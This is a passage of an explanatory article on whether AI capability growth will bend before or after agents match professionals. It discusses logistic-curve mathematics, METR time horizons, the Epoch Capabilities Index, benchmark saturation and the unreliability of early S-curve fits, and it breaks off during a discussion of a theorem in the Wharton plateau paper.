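# Whether AI progress will level off before or after AI agents match humans on most intellectual tasks

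## What the question asks

AI systems have improved quickly since about 2019, and on some measures the improvement has been close to exponential. Growth of that kind cannot last forever. Forecasters disagree about whether it will slow before or after AI agents can do most intellectual work as well as competent professionals. (An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor, that works through a task over many steps by itself.)

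People who doubt that AI will match humans on most intellectual tasks often respond to charts of rising AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that exponentials eventually flatten, but argues that the slowdown may come too late to matter. The total number of cases in an epidemic also follows an S-curve, which flattens because almost everyone has already caught the disease.

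Both sides can accept that AI progress has a ceiling. They disagree about how high it is compared with human ability. A little algebra makes that comparison precise.

### Human level and the ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time, so that its doubling time stays fixed. The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

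Here y is ability at time t, k sets the pace of growth, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. Long before t0, the curve is almost exactly the exponential L·exp(k(t − t0)), with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k. At t0 the curve reaches L/2 and its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

A logistic curve's percentage growth starts slowing before the inflection point. The curve satisfies dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling, so its percentage growth rate is k(1 − y/L), which falls as y rises. That rate is down to 90% of its original level when y reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and to half at the inflection point.

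A bend is a lasting fall in the growth rate, whether or not progress then levels off. If AI ability doubled every four months for years and then every twelve months from then on, progress would have bent without levelling off, and ability would still eventually pass any fixed threshold.

Now let H be human level, measured on the same scale as y. On a logistic curve there are three possibilities:

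- If H is below L/2, AI reaches human level before the inflection point.
- If H is between L/2 and L, the inflection point comes first, and AI reaches human level anyway.
- If H is above L, AI never reaches human level.

The slogan is compatible with all of these. To find the timing, set y = H and solve for t:

t_H − t0 = (1/k) ln(H/(L − H))

The logarithm is negative when H is below half the ceiling, positive when H is above half, and undefined once H reaches L. Suppose the early doubling time is four months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal (2026) reports for recent models in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Then k is about 0.173 per month. If H is a tenth of the ceiling, ln(1/9) is −2.2, so AI reaches human level about 13 months before the inflection point, compared with about 13 months after it if H is nine-tenths of the ceiling.

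The bend adds a delay of −(1/k) ln(1 − H/L) compared with an exponential that never bends.

| H as a share of L | When AI reaches human level | Delay caused by the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 months before the inflection point | 2 days |
| 10% | 13 months before | 0.6 months |
| 50% | at the inflection point | 4 months |
| 90% | 13 months after | 13 months |
| 99% | 27 months after | 27 months |

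So whether the inflection point comes before human level matters less than one might expect. Even if human level is at 90% of the ceiling, the slowdown delays reaching it by about a year. For the inflection point to come first and AI still to reach human level, the ceiling must also be between one and two times human level. Someone whose uncertainty about the ceiling is spread evenly on a log scale over a thousandfold range around human level should give that about a 10% chance, or more if something about how AI learns ties its ceiling to human ability. Most of the disagreement is about whether the ceiling is well above human level or below it.

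These figures hold for the logistic curve, but AI progress may not follow it. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling and flattens more gradually.

### When a test runs out of marks

Scores on an AI benchmark, a standard set of test problems, can level off even while AI systems improve as fast as before. No score can exceed 100%, so scores must flatten once systems get close to that limit. Most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of their release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

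In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players are not told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying things. The scoring compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people need. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that human testers could solve every game, while the most capable AI systems at the time scored below 1%.

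By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on a second setup, which uses an adapter to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also came from the setup with the adapter.

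The best scores rise steeply over time to 100%, which no later model can exceed. The plateau that follows will not show whether AI is still improving, because a far more capable system would also score 100%. A test can also be too hard to show progress. Ho and colleagues observe that GPT-2 was substantially more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scores can also differ when the model is the same. GPT-6 Astra's two September scores were 37 points apart because of the test setup and its settings.

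### Two measures without a top mark

To see whether ability itself is bending, researchers need a measure with no built-in maximum. Two are in wide use.

The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the easiest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, took three seconds. A much harder one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, took eight hours. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and for each agent the researchers fitted the curve

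p = sigmoid(b(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and b controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. If the required success rate is 80% instead, horizons come out four to six times shorter.

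The sigmoid in this formula describes how one system's success falls as tasks get longer. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years is S-shaped. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) emphasises that the calculation does not use release dates. METR therefore found the exponential trend in horizons in its data rather than assuming it.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed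 results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

A scale based on human working time has no upper limit, but any actual set of tasks does, so without longer tasks the scale can eventually fail to register further progress. In May 2026 METR warned that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update in November. It added tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

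The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Picture a large table with AI models down the side, benchmarks along the top and scores in the cells. Most cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every test: the founding paper by Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a full table. The method gives each model an ability number C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts every score as

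score = sigmoid(a(C − D))

A computer then searches for the numbers that give predicted scores closest to the real ones. This can place two models on one scale even if they never answered the same questions. For example, if an old model and a middling one took the same easy test, and the middling one and a new one took the same hard test, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one.

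This arrangement also corrects for some of the flattening of scores near 100%. On a given benchmark, a rise from 88% to 95% represents about the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Epoch AI now draws on 41 benchmarks and sets no maximum for the index. It still has to keep adding harder tests, because it couldn't determine the ability of a model that got perfect scores on all of them.

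### The choice of axis

Neither scale has a natural unit. In the ECI's formula, for example, every predicted score stays the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the founding paper's units, GPT-5 was at 2.65.

The time horizon has a real unit, minutes of human working time, but treating it as a measure of AI ability takes a further assumption. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

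Errors in the human timings also affect time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that equals about five months of progress. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of the trend is more certain than the level it has reached.

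The shape of a progress curve depends partly on which measure is plotted. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores (C) predicted time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85) through the formula horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58). The best models' scores had been rising by about 0.55 a year, which makes a straight line. Under the formula, the same rise makes the horizon grow about 7.6-fold a year, which makes an exponential curve. People can therefore use much the same facts as evidence of steady, unspectacular progress or of an explosion, depending on which chart they show.

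Asking whether AI will reach human level before or after the inflection point makes sense only for a stated measure, because changing the scale can make the inflection point disappear. A logistic curve, for example, has no inflection point on a logarithmic axis, because it curves over from the start. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the month in which AI passes human level, as long as systems and people stay in the same order, so asking whether AI ever reaches human level makes sense for any measure that ranks them the same way.

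Whether progress appears to slow also depends on the measure, but METR's time horizon and Epoch's ECI nearly agree on this. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that relation holds, the same slowdown would appear as a longer doubling time on METR's chart and fewer points a year on Epoch's.

### What "most intellectual tasks" could mean

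In this dispute, human level means the point at which AI agents match competent professionals on most intellectual tasks. "Most" could be measured by kinds of task, hours of work or wages. A system might handle most kinds of office task but fail at the few that take up most of the day. "Match" needs a specified success rate, and few employers would consider a worker competent if they failed at half of their assignments.

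It also matters which professionals the agents are compared with. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real problems in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. An agent that keeps up with a capable newcomer can therefore be far behind somebody who knows the project. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, closing that gap would take nine to 17 months.

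No single number of hours on METR's scale marks human level. METR says that an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge picked up over months, and results that no program can score.

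Other definitions set different thresholds. The ARC Prize Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, so it has met the efficiency half of that standard on those levels, though "any skill" covers far more than grid games. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that a puzzle score does not show whether a model meets that standard.

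The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers, even if the humans were the best in the world. The milestone covers one profession rather than most, but it requires more than competence, so AI could reach it either before or after human level.

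### The main positions

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass humans soon, and all of them forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the growth rate is rising because AI systems already do much to speed up the development of better ones. Alexander makes the weaker claim that a trend nobody fully understands should by default last about as long again as it already has, and that anyone who expects it to stop sooner should explain why.

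On the other side, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and forecast a plateau. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, however fast test scores rise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls GPT-6 Astra impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he predicts that it will perform best where a computer can check the answer and have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, measured performance could keep rising for years without AI reaching human level on most work.

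METR declines to fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

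## Why early data cannot locate the bend in an S-curve

METR's reason for not fitting an S-curve applies to almost anything that is still growing fast. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the equation behind the curves. The initial growth rate determines the early part of the curve. The bend and the final level depend on whatever eventually limits growth, which has almost no effect early on.

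### Growth and damping

Sandberg and colleagues describe every S-curve with one equation:

y′ = k·D(y)·y

Here y′ is the speed at which y grows and k is the early growth rate. D is the damping term, the share of the early growth rate that remains once the quantity has reached y. It starts at 1, falls as y rises, and reaches 0 at the ceiling L. While D is close to 1, the equation is nearly y′ = ky, so y grows almost exponentially. The inflection point comes where D(y)·y is largest, because growth is fastest there.

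On a logistic curve, the damping term D is 1 − y/L, which falls linearly to zero as y rises to the ceiling L. In other processes, D can stay near 1 for a long time and then collapse, or drop early and then decline slowly.

Rearranging the equation gives D(y) = y′/(ky), so measurements of growth so far give D at every level y has already passed. But the ceiling is the level at which D reaches 0, which is always above those levels. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling only by assuming how D behaves at levels y has not yet reached.

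Sandberg and colleagues give an example, D(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), in which early data cannot locate the bend at all. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is more than 1, so D is exactly 1 and growth is perfectly exponential. At L/2, D begins to fall, and growth stops speeding up at the same moment. Data from before that point contain no sign of the change. If y had been doubling every four months, it would reach 90% of its ceiling a little over six months after exponential growth ended.

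The paper plots this curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Suppose that human level is 1, and that AI is now at 0.2 and doubling every four months. The four curves then have the same past and very different futures:

| Ceiling | Time until the inflection point | When AI reaches human level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | never |
| 1 | 5 months | never, though it gets ever closer |
| 2 | 9 months | in 9 months, at the inflection point |
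| 5 | 15 months | in 9 months, before the inflection point |

Measuring the past more often or more accurately wouldn't help determine L, because the four histories are identical. Statisticians call a quantity like L unidentifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data.

Few real processes have a damping term with such a sharp corner, but some may come close. Marketing researchers divide the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales figures come only from the first two groups. If the other three, who make up most of the eventual market, behave differently, those figures contain no information about them. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. Two versions, with quite different levels of immunity and incubation periods, produced the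 same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

Even waiting until the inflection point doesn't always show where a curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues drew four curves that follow the same path up to an inflection point at 0.5, then diverge and level off at ceilings ranging from 0.67 to 1.

### Small errors in the data

If a curve is logistic, three perfect measurements, however early, are enough to calculate its growth rate k, its ceiling L and the date of its inflection point. But the calculation is extremely sensitive to measurement errors.

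Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 and an early doubling time of four months, and has now reached 1. Three yearly readings, ending now, would be 0.01733, 0.1370 and 1, and a logistic curve fitted to them has the correct ceiling of 10. If the middle reading is 5% too high, the estimated ceiling falls to 4.8, and if it is 5% too low, the fit gives no ceiling because the growth rate appears to be rising. Measurements of AI ability have errors much larger than 5%.

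More readings help, but less than one might hope. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. They took five readings, at times −5 to −1, with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.05. The true values ran from 0.007 to 0.27, and the first three were smaller than the typical error. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of possible values and reweights them according to the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04.

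The simulation only weakly supports Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion that knowing more about the process gives better estimates. Before any data were included, the method treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average of those is 1, the true value, so with k unknown, the data moved the average estimate away from the truth. Knowing k removed most of that bias but increased the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. A single estimate was therefore about as far from the truth whether or not k was known. The starting range also ruled out any estimate above 2, so the simulation understates how far off a fit can be.

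Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, ran a larger test without that limit, using 10,000 simulated logistic curves for each condition, with 50 readings apiece and fairly small errors. When the readings stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times its true value, and the median estimate of the time left until the inflection point was seven years instead of the true ten. Both estimates stayed too low until the readings covered 30–40% of the curve, while estimates of k were nearly right throughout.

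Those results come from a fitting method that suited the errors in the simulated data. Wagenvoort also tried non-linear least squares on the raw values, a method that did not suit those errors. The median estimate of the ceiling with this method was 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

### Why fitted curves bend too soon

S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that they usually place it close to the date of the forecast, whenever the forecast is made. In one simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection date kept moving later as the forecast date did, until the real inflection point arrived.

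The inflection point of a logistic curve falls at half its ceiling, so placing it in the present implies a ceiling of twice the current level. Early estimates drift towards that figure, which is a defensible guess for someone who knows only that the ceiling is higher than the current level. (Similar reasoning about time gives Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan should last about as long again as it has so far.) But a fast-growing quantity spends very little time near half its ceiling. A logistic curve that starts out doubling every four months climbs from a quarter of its ceiling to three-quarters in 13 months, so someone who placed the midpoint in the present every year would be wrong almost every time.

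Estimates of the ceiling are less biased towards the current level when the data are clean. Wagenvoort's median estimate at 5% of the curve was too low, but it was eight times the current level rather than twice.

Marketing researchers had the same problem with the Bass model, a standard description of how a new product spreads. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) reports that the estimated market size is often close to the number of people who have already bought the product. Across twelve innovations, the estimate rose by about 5% for each 10% rise in the number of buyers. Simulations showed that it could be 20% too low even when the model was exactly right.

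Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, because real ceilings are often far more than twice the current level. If damping sets in quickly while the growing quantity is still small, they would instead treat the estimate as an upper bound.

That exception seems backwards, at least for clean data. If damping starts quickly and then eases, a logistic fit extrapolates the early slowdown and puts the ceiling too low, so the lower bound holds. The bound fails when damping starts late and suddenly, as with D(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L). Growth is then exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, and a logistic fit to data from that stretch would put the ceiling much too high or show none. So the rule is a useful correction for noisy data on a gradual slowdown, but it doesn't protect against a limit that hasn't yet started to slow growth.

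### Forecasts of oil and COVID-19

In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He assumed that the total amount of oil extracted follows an S-curve over time, so yearly production follows a bell curve. American production did peak in 1970, and it fell for most of the next four decades, until producers learned to extract oil from shale. The US Energy Information Administration, in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), forecasts 13.8 million barrels a day for the year, just above the 2025 record.

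World oil production had still not entered a lasting decline when Sandberg and colleagues reviewed the predictions in 2021, despite many papers predicting an imminent peak. Not all of these papers used S-curves directly. The forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil is finite, but they could not locate the ceiling just by knowing that it existed.

COVID-19 provided a faster test of logistic forecasts. One peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 combined a logistic curve with machine learning and predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections, with a peak in late October. By September 2021 the actual total was at least ten times that. Logistic curves had fitted the Chinese outbreaks well, but only in retrospect. New waves and government decisions explain some of the failures elsewhere, but Sandberg and colleagues note that the forecasts were consistently too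 low and predicted endings too early.

Fitting a logistic curve also assumes that growth will stop, when it might only slow down. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) shows the difference in a model of Spain's first lockdown, where people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. If each infected person would otherwise infect R0 others, the lockdown eventually shrinks the epidemic only if R0·p/(q + p) is below 1. If it is above 1, infections settle into a new exponential with a longer doubling time, and keep growing until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases, and near the threshold the two cases look much the same for a while.

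Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak does not make the forecast wrong, but the data alone left both outcomes open. Better data would not have solved the problem, because the range of possible futures still widened very quickly when they repeated the exercise with error-free data generated by the model itself.

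For AI, this means that even a confirmed bend would not show that a ceiling was close.

### The case for logistic forecasting

Some forecasters have more faith in S-curves. Theodore Modis had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits to historical data by the time of *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), and he regards logistic growth as something like a natural law. He expects it wherever a well-defined "species" that can multiply competes for a limited niche, such as a product spreading among a fixed number of buyers.

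Modis also has error estimates, which most S-curve forecasts lack. Debecker and Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to build tables of expected errors. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis later put the confidence level at 95%.

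Using these tables means assuming that the curve is logistic and estimating how much of it the data cover. But people disagree about whether AI progress is near the halfway point. The estimate can come from fitting a curve to the data, but early fits tend to place the midpoint in the present, so a forecaster could look up the error for half a curve when the data cover only a twentieth of it.

In his contribution to Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues' *Forecasting* (2020), Modis accepts that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data make this bias worse. To counter it, he suggests running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within his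 expected error.

The forecast also depends on which figures Modis fits. He argues for using the total number of units sold if a product will eventually disappear, and yearly figures if it will last. For Microsoft's revenue, the two choices gave very different forecasts. Modis sensibly leaves the decision to the forecaster's judgment, but this means that much of the forecast comes from outside the data.

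When marketers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the period covered by the data. If it had happened many times, the curve already included its effect. By the same logic, another new training method is no reason to expect AI progress to depart from its trend, because past methods helped produce that trend.

Choosing the best-fitting curve still requires judgment. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models previously recommended for forecasting technology and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then generated data from known models and checked whether the usual tests could recover the right one. Narrowing the choice to a class was easier than picking the best model, and goodness of fit alone was not enough to identify the right model. Averaging the forecasts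 of several models tended to work better than relying on one. The fit becomes more certain as the curve nears its end, but *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that there is little left to forecast by then.

### Knowledge from outside the curve

Wagenvoort proposes a correction for estimates of the ceiling that are too low. The method simulates many curves with the estimated growth rate and error size, measures how far fits to those curves underestimate the ceiling, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. In simulations where the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, this raised the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1 times the true ceiling. But the method works only if the forecaster knows what kind of curve and errors produced the data.

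Wagenvoort also uses the histories of 120 earlier technologies to decide in advance which curve shapes are plausible, and the resulting forecasts have well-calibrated ranges. These ranges can be very wide. For solar power in 2050, the 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference. A range that wide for AI could easily have human level in the middle.

Understanding the mechanism behind a curve can reveal more about where it will bend than early data alone. In epidemiology, R0 is the number of people each infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. In the simplest models, where people mix at random, infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. If R0 is 3, that share is two-thirds. Because the formula is derived from how infections spread, it gives a turning point before the case counts show any bend. But Sandberg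 and colleagues warn that estimates of R0 are very uncertain early in a new epidemic, when people need them most.

Nobody has a comparable formula for AI ability, and it is not obvious what would correspond to the susceptible population. A sigmoid that fits AI progress well, like the one behind the Wharton team's plateau forecast, therefore can't show that the bend is near. A sigmoid fitted in any earlier year would probably have put the bend near that year too.

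A good exponential fit doesn't show that the bend is far away. The ceilings it rules out depend on how growth slows. If growth is logistic and the growth rate has fallen by less than 10%, the ceiling is at least ten times the current level. But if progress depends on something that could run out suddenly, the same trend is compatible with a ceiling at twice the current level or lower. To tell which case applies, a forecaster has to know what AI progress uses up and how much of it is left.

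## The plateau forecast of February 2026 and the measurements since

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and found that AI progress had passed its inflection point eight months earlier. Their curve levels off at about three and a half hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added a system whose horizon it now estimates at about 12 hours. Comparing the forecast with that measurement is the most direct test so far of the idea that AI progress is already levelling off.

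### METR's seven-month trend

The Wharton team were responding to the study by Kwa and colleagues, which METR first released in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its tasks came from three collections: a set of 66 short software tasks; HCAST, a varied set of problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity; and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

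After estimating each system's horizon h, the researchers fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

log h = β0 + β1·d

Here d is the system's release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth in h, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/β1. That doubling time was about seven months for the period since 2019. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, the growth rate was within 11% of the long-run rate.

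"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, and a working month is about 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months per doubling.

METR compared the exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fit the data much better than either. METR discussed a sigmoid only in an appendix, where it put the inflection point far in the future.

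### The Wharton team's two models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, objected that this brief discussion could not rule out a plateau. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. To METR's horizons for these models they fitted the curve

h = γ·sigmoid(δ1·d + δ2)

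where γ is the ceiling, δ1 sets the pace and δ2 shifts the curve in time. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025.

The curve's ceiling is twice its value in early June 2025. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore pass through roughly 100 minutes in early June and level off at a little over 200. A rough refit to METR's horizons gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

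Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which separates two technologies. One is the base language model. The other is reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced this with o1-preview in September 2024. The second model multiplies the two:

h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

Here b is the quality of the best base models at date d, and r is the quality of reasoning. The term with r applies only to models trained to reason. When b and r are both sigmoids, b has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r has its on 6 June 2026.

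This model is better justified than the simple curve. New technologies often improve fastest soon after their introduction, and reasoning models were little more than a year old. On this account, base models improved exponentially until larger ones became too expensive, and further gains then came from reasoning. METR's trend looks smooth because one wave of improvement followed another. Extending the trend therefore assumes further breakthroughs, and without them the exponential growth will end.

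Ge and colleagues compared the fits by squaring each curve's errors in minutes and averaging the squares over the 15 models. The last column gives the square root of that average, which is roughly the curve's typical error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
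| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The simple sigmoid's lead in this table comes mostly from the researchers' choice to measure errors in minutes and square them. A 20% error in GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes is 28 minutes, while a 20% error in GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes is about one minute. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 650 times as much. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the curve, which can be far off for older models while adding little to the total error. The sigmoid that best fits METR's figures in minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly 15 seconds in March 2023. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, while METR measured two seconds.

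Kwa and colleagues fitted logarithms instead, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. Epoch AI also uses the logarithm of METR's horizons in its test of whether AI progress has sped up. Logarithms suit the measurements better. METR's confidence interval is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, so both estimates could be off by a factor of about two either way. In minutes, the uncertainty is more than 25 times as large for GPT-5, but least squares in minutes treats the two estimates as equally precise. A similar mismatch in Wagenvoort's simulations made the estimated ceilings vary over a hundredfold range.

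The table also compares curves fitted to minimise different kinds of error. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors on a logarithmic scale, but Ge and colleagues scored it on errors in minutes. An exponential fitted to minimise errors in minutes would miss by about 9 minutes instead of 18. The sigmoid still does better, missing by 5, but it has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential.

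The two-part model can imitate the simple sigmoid almost perfectly, because setting γ2 close to zero removes the reasoning term. With exponentials in place of sigmoids, it can imitate METR's curve in the same way. A model that contains another as a special case should always be able to fit at least as well, but both larger models do far worse in the table because Ge and colleagues fitted them to the agents' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to horizons in minutes. This is another reason the errors in the table are weak evidence about which shape is right.

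Fitting logarithms also has a weakness, because a recent slowdown barely changes the fit. The horizon doubled about 12 times between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An exponential accounted for 98% of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.98), and R² would still have been high if the last doubling had come several months late. Ge and colleagues were right that a good exponential fit did not rule out a bend in 2025.

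The choice of scale also explains why the two teams fitted the same equation and got opposite answers. On a logarithmic axis, a logistic curve can only bend downwards. If the data on that axis are straight or bend upwards, the best logistic fit has a ceiling so high that the curve is practically exponential. Measured in minutes, progress slowed briefly in late 2025. The horizon rose by 82 minutes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to GPT-5 in August, or about 15 minutes a month. It rose by 35 minutes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, or about 10 minutes a month. The inflection point in June depends heavily on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

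On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the Wharton paper, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 170 tasks. This was well above the implied ceiling of 210 minutes. The paper's 15 models do not include Opus 4.5. The confidence interval for its horizon, 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling, so this one measurement did not refute the curve. Adding it to the data would still have moved the inflection point later.

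### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of their second model, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = sigmoid(x − α) · sigmoid(x − 2α) · … · sigmoid(x − kα)

Here x is time and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Before time 0, f grows almost exactly like e^(kx). Between the first inflection point and the last, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter and 1, so growth is essentially over.

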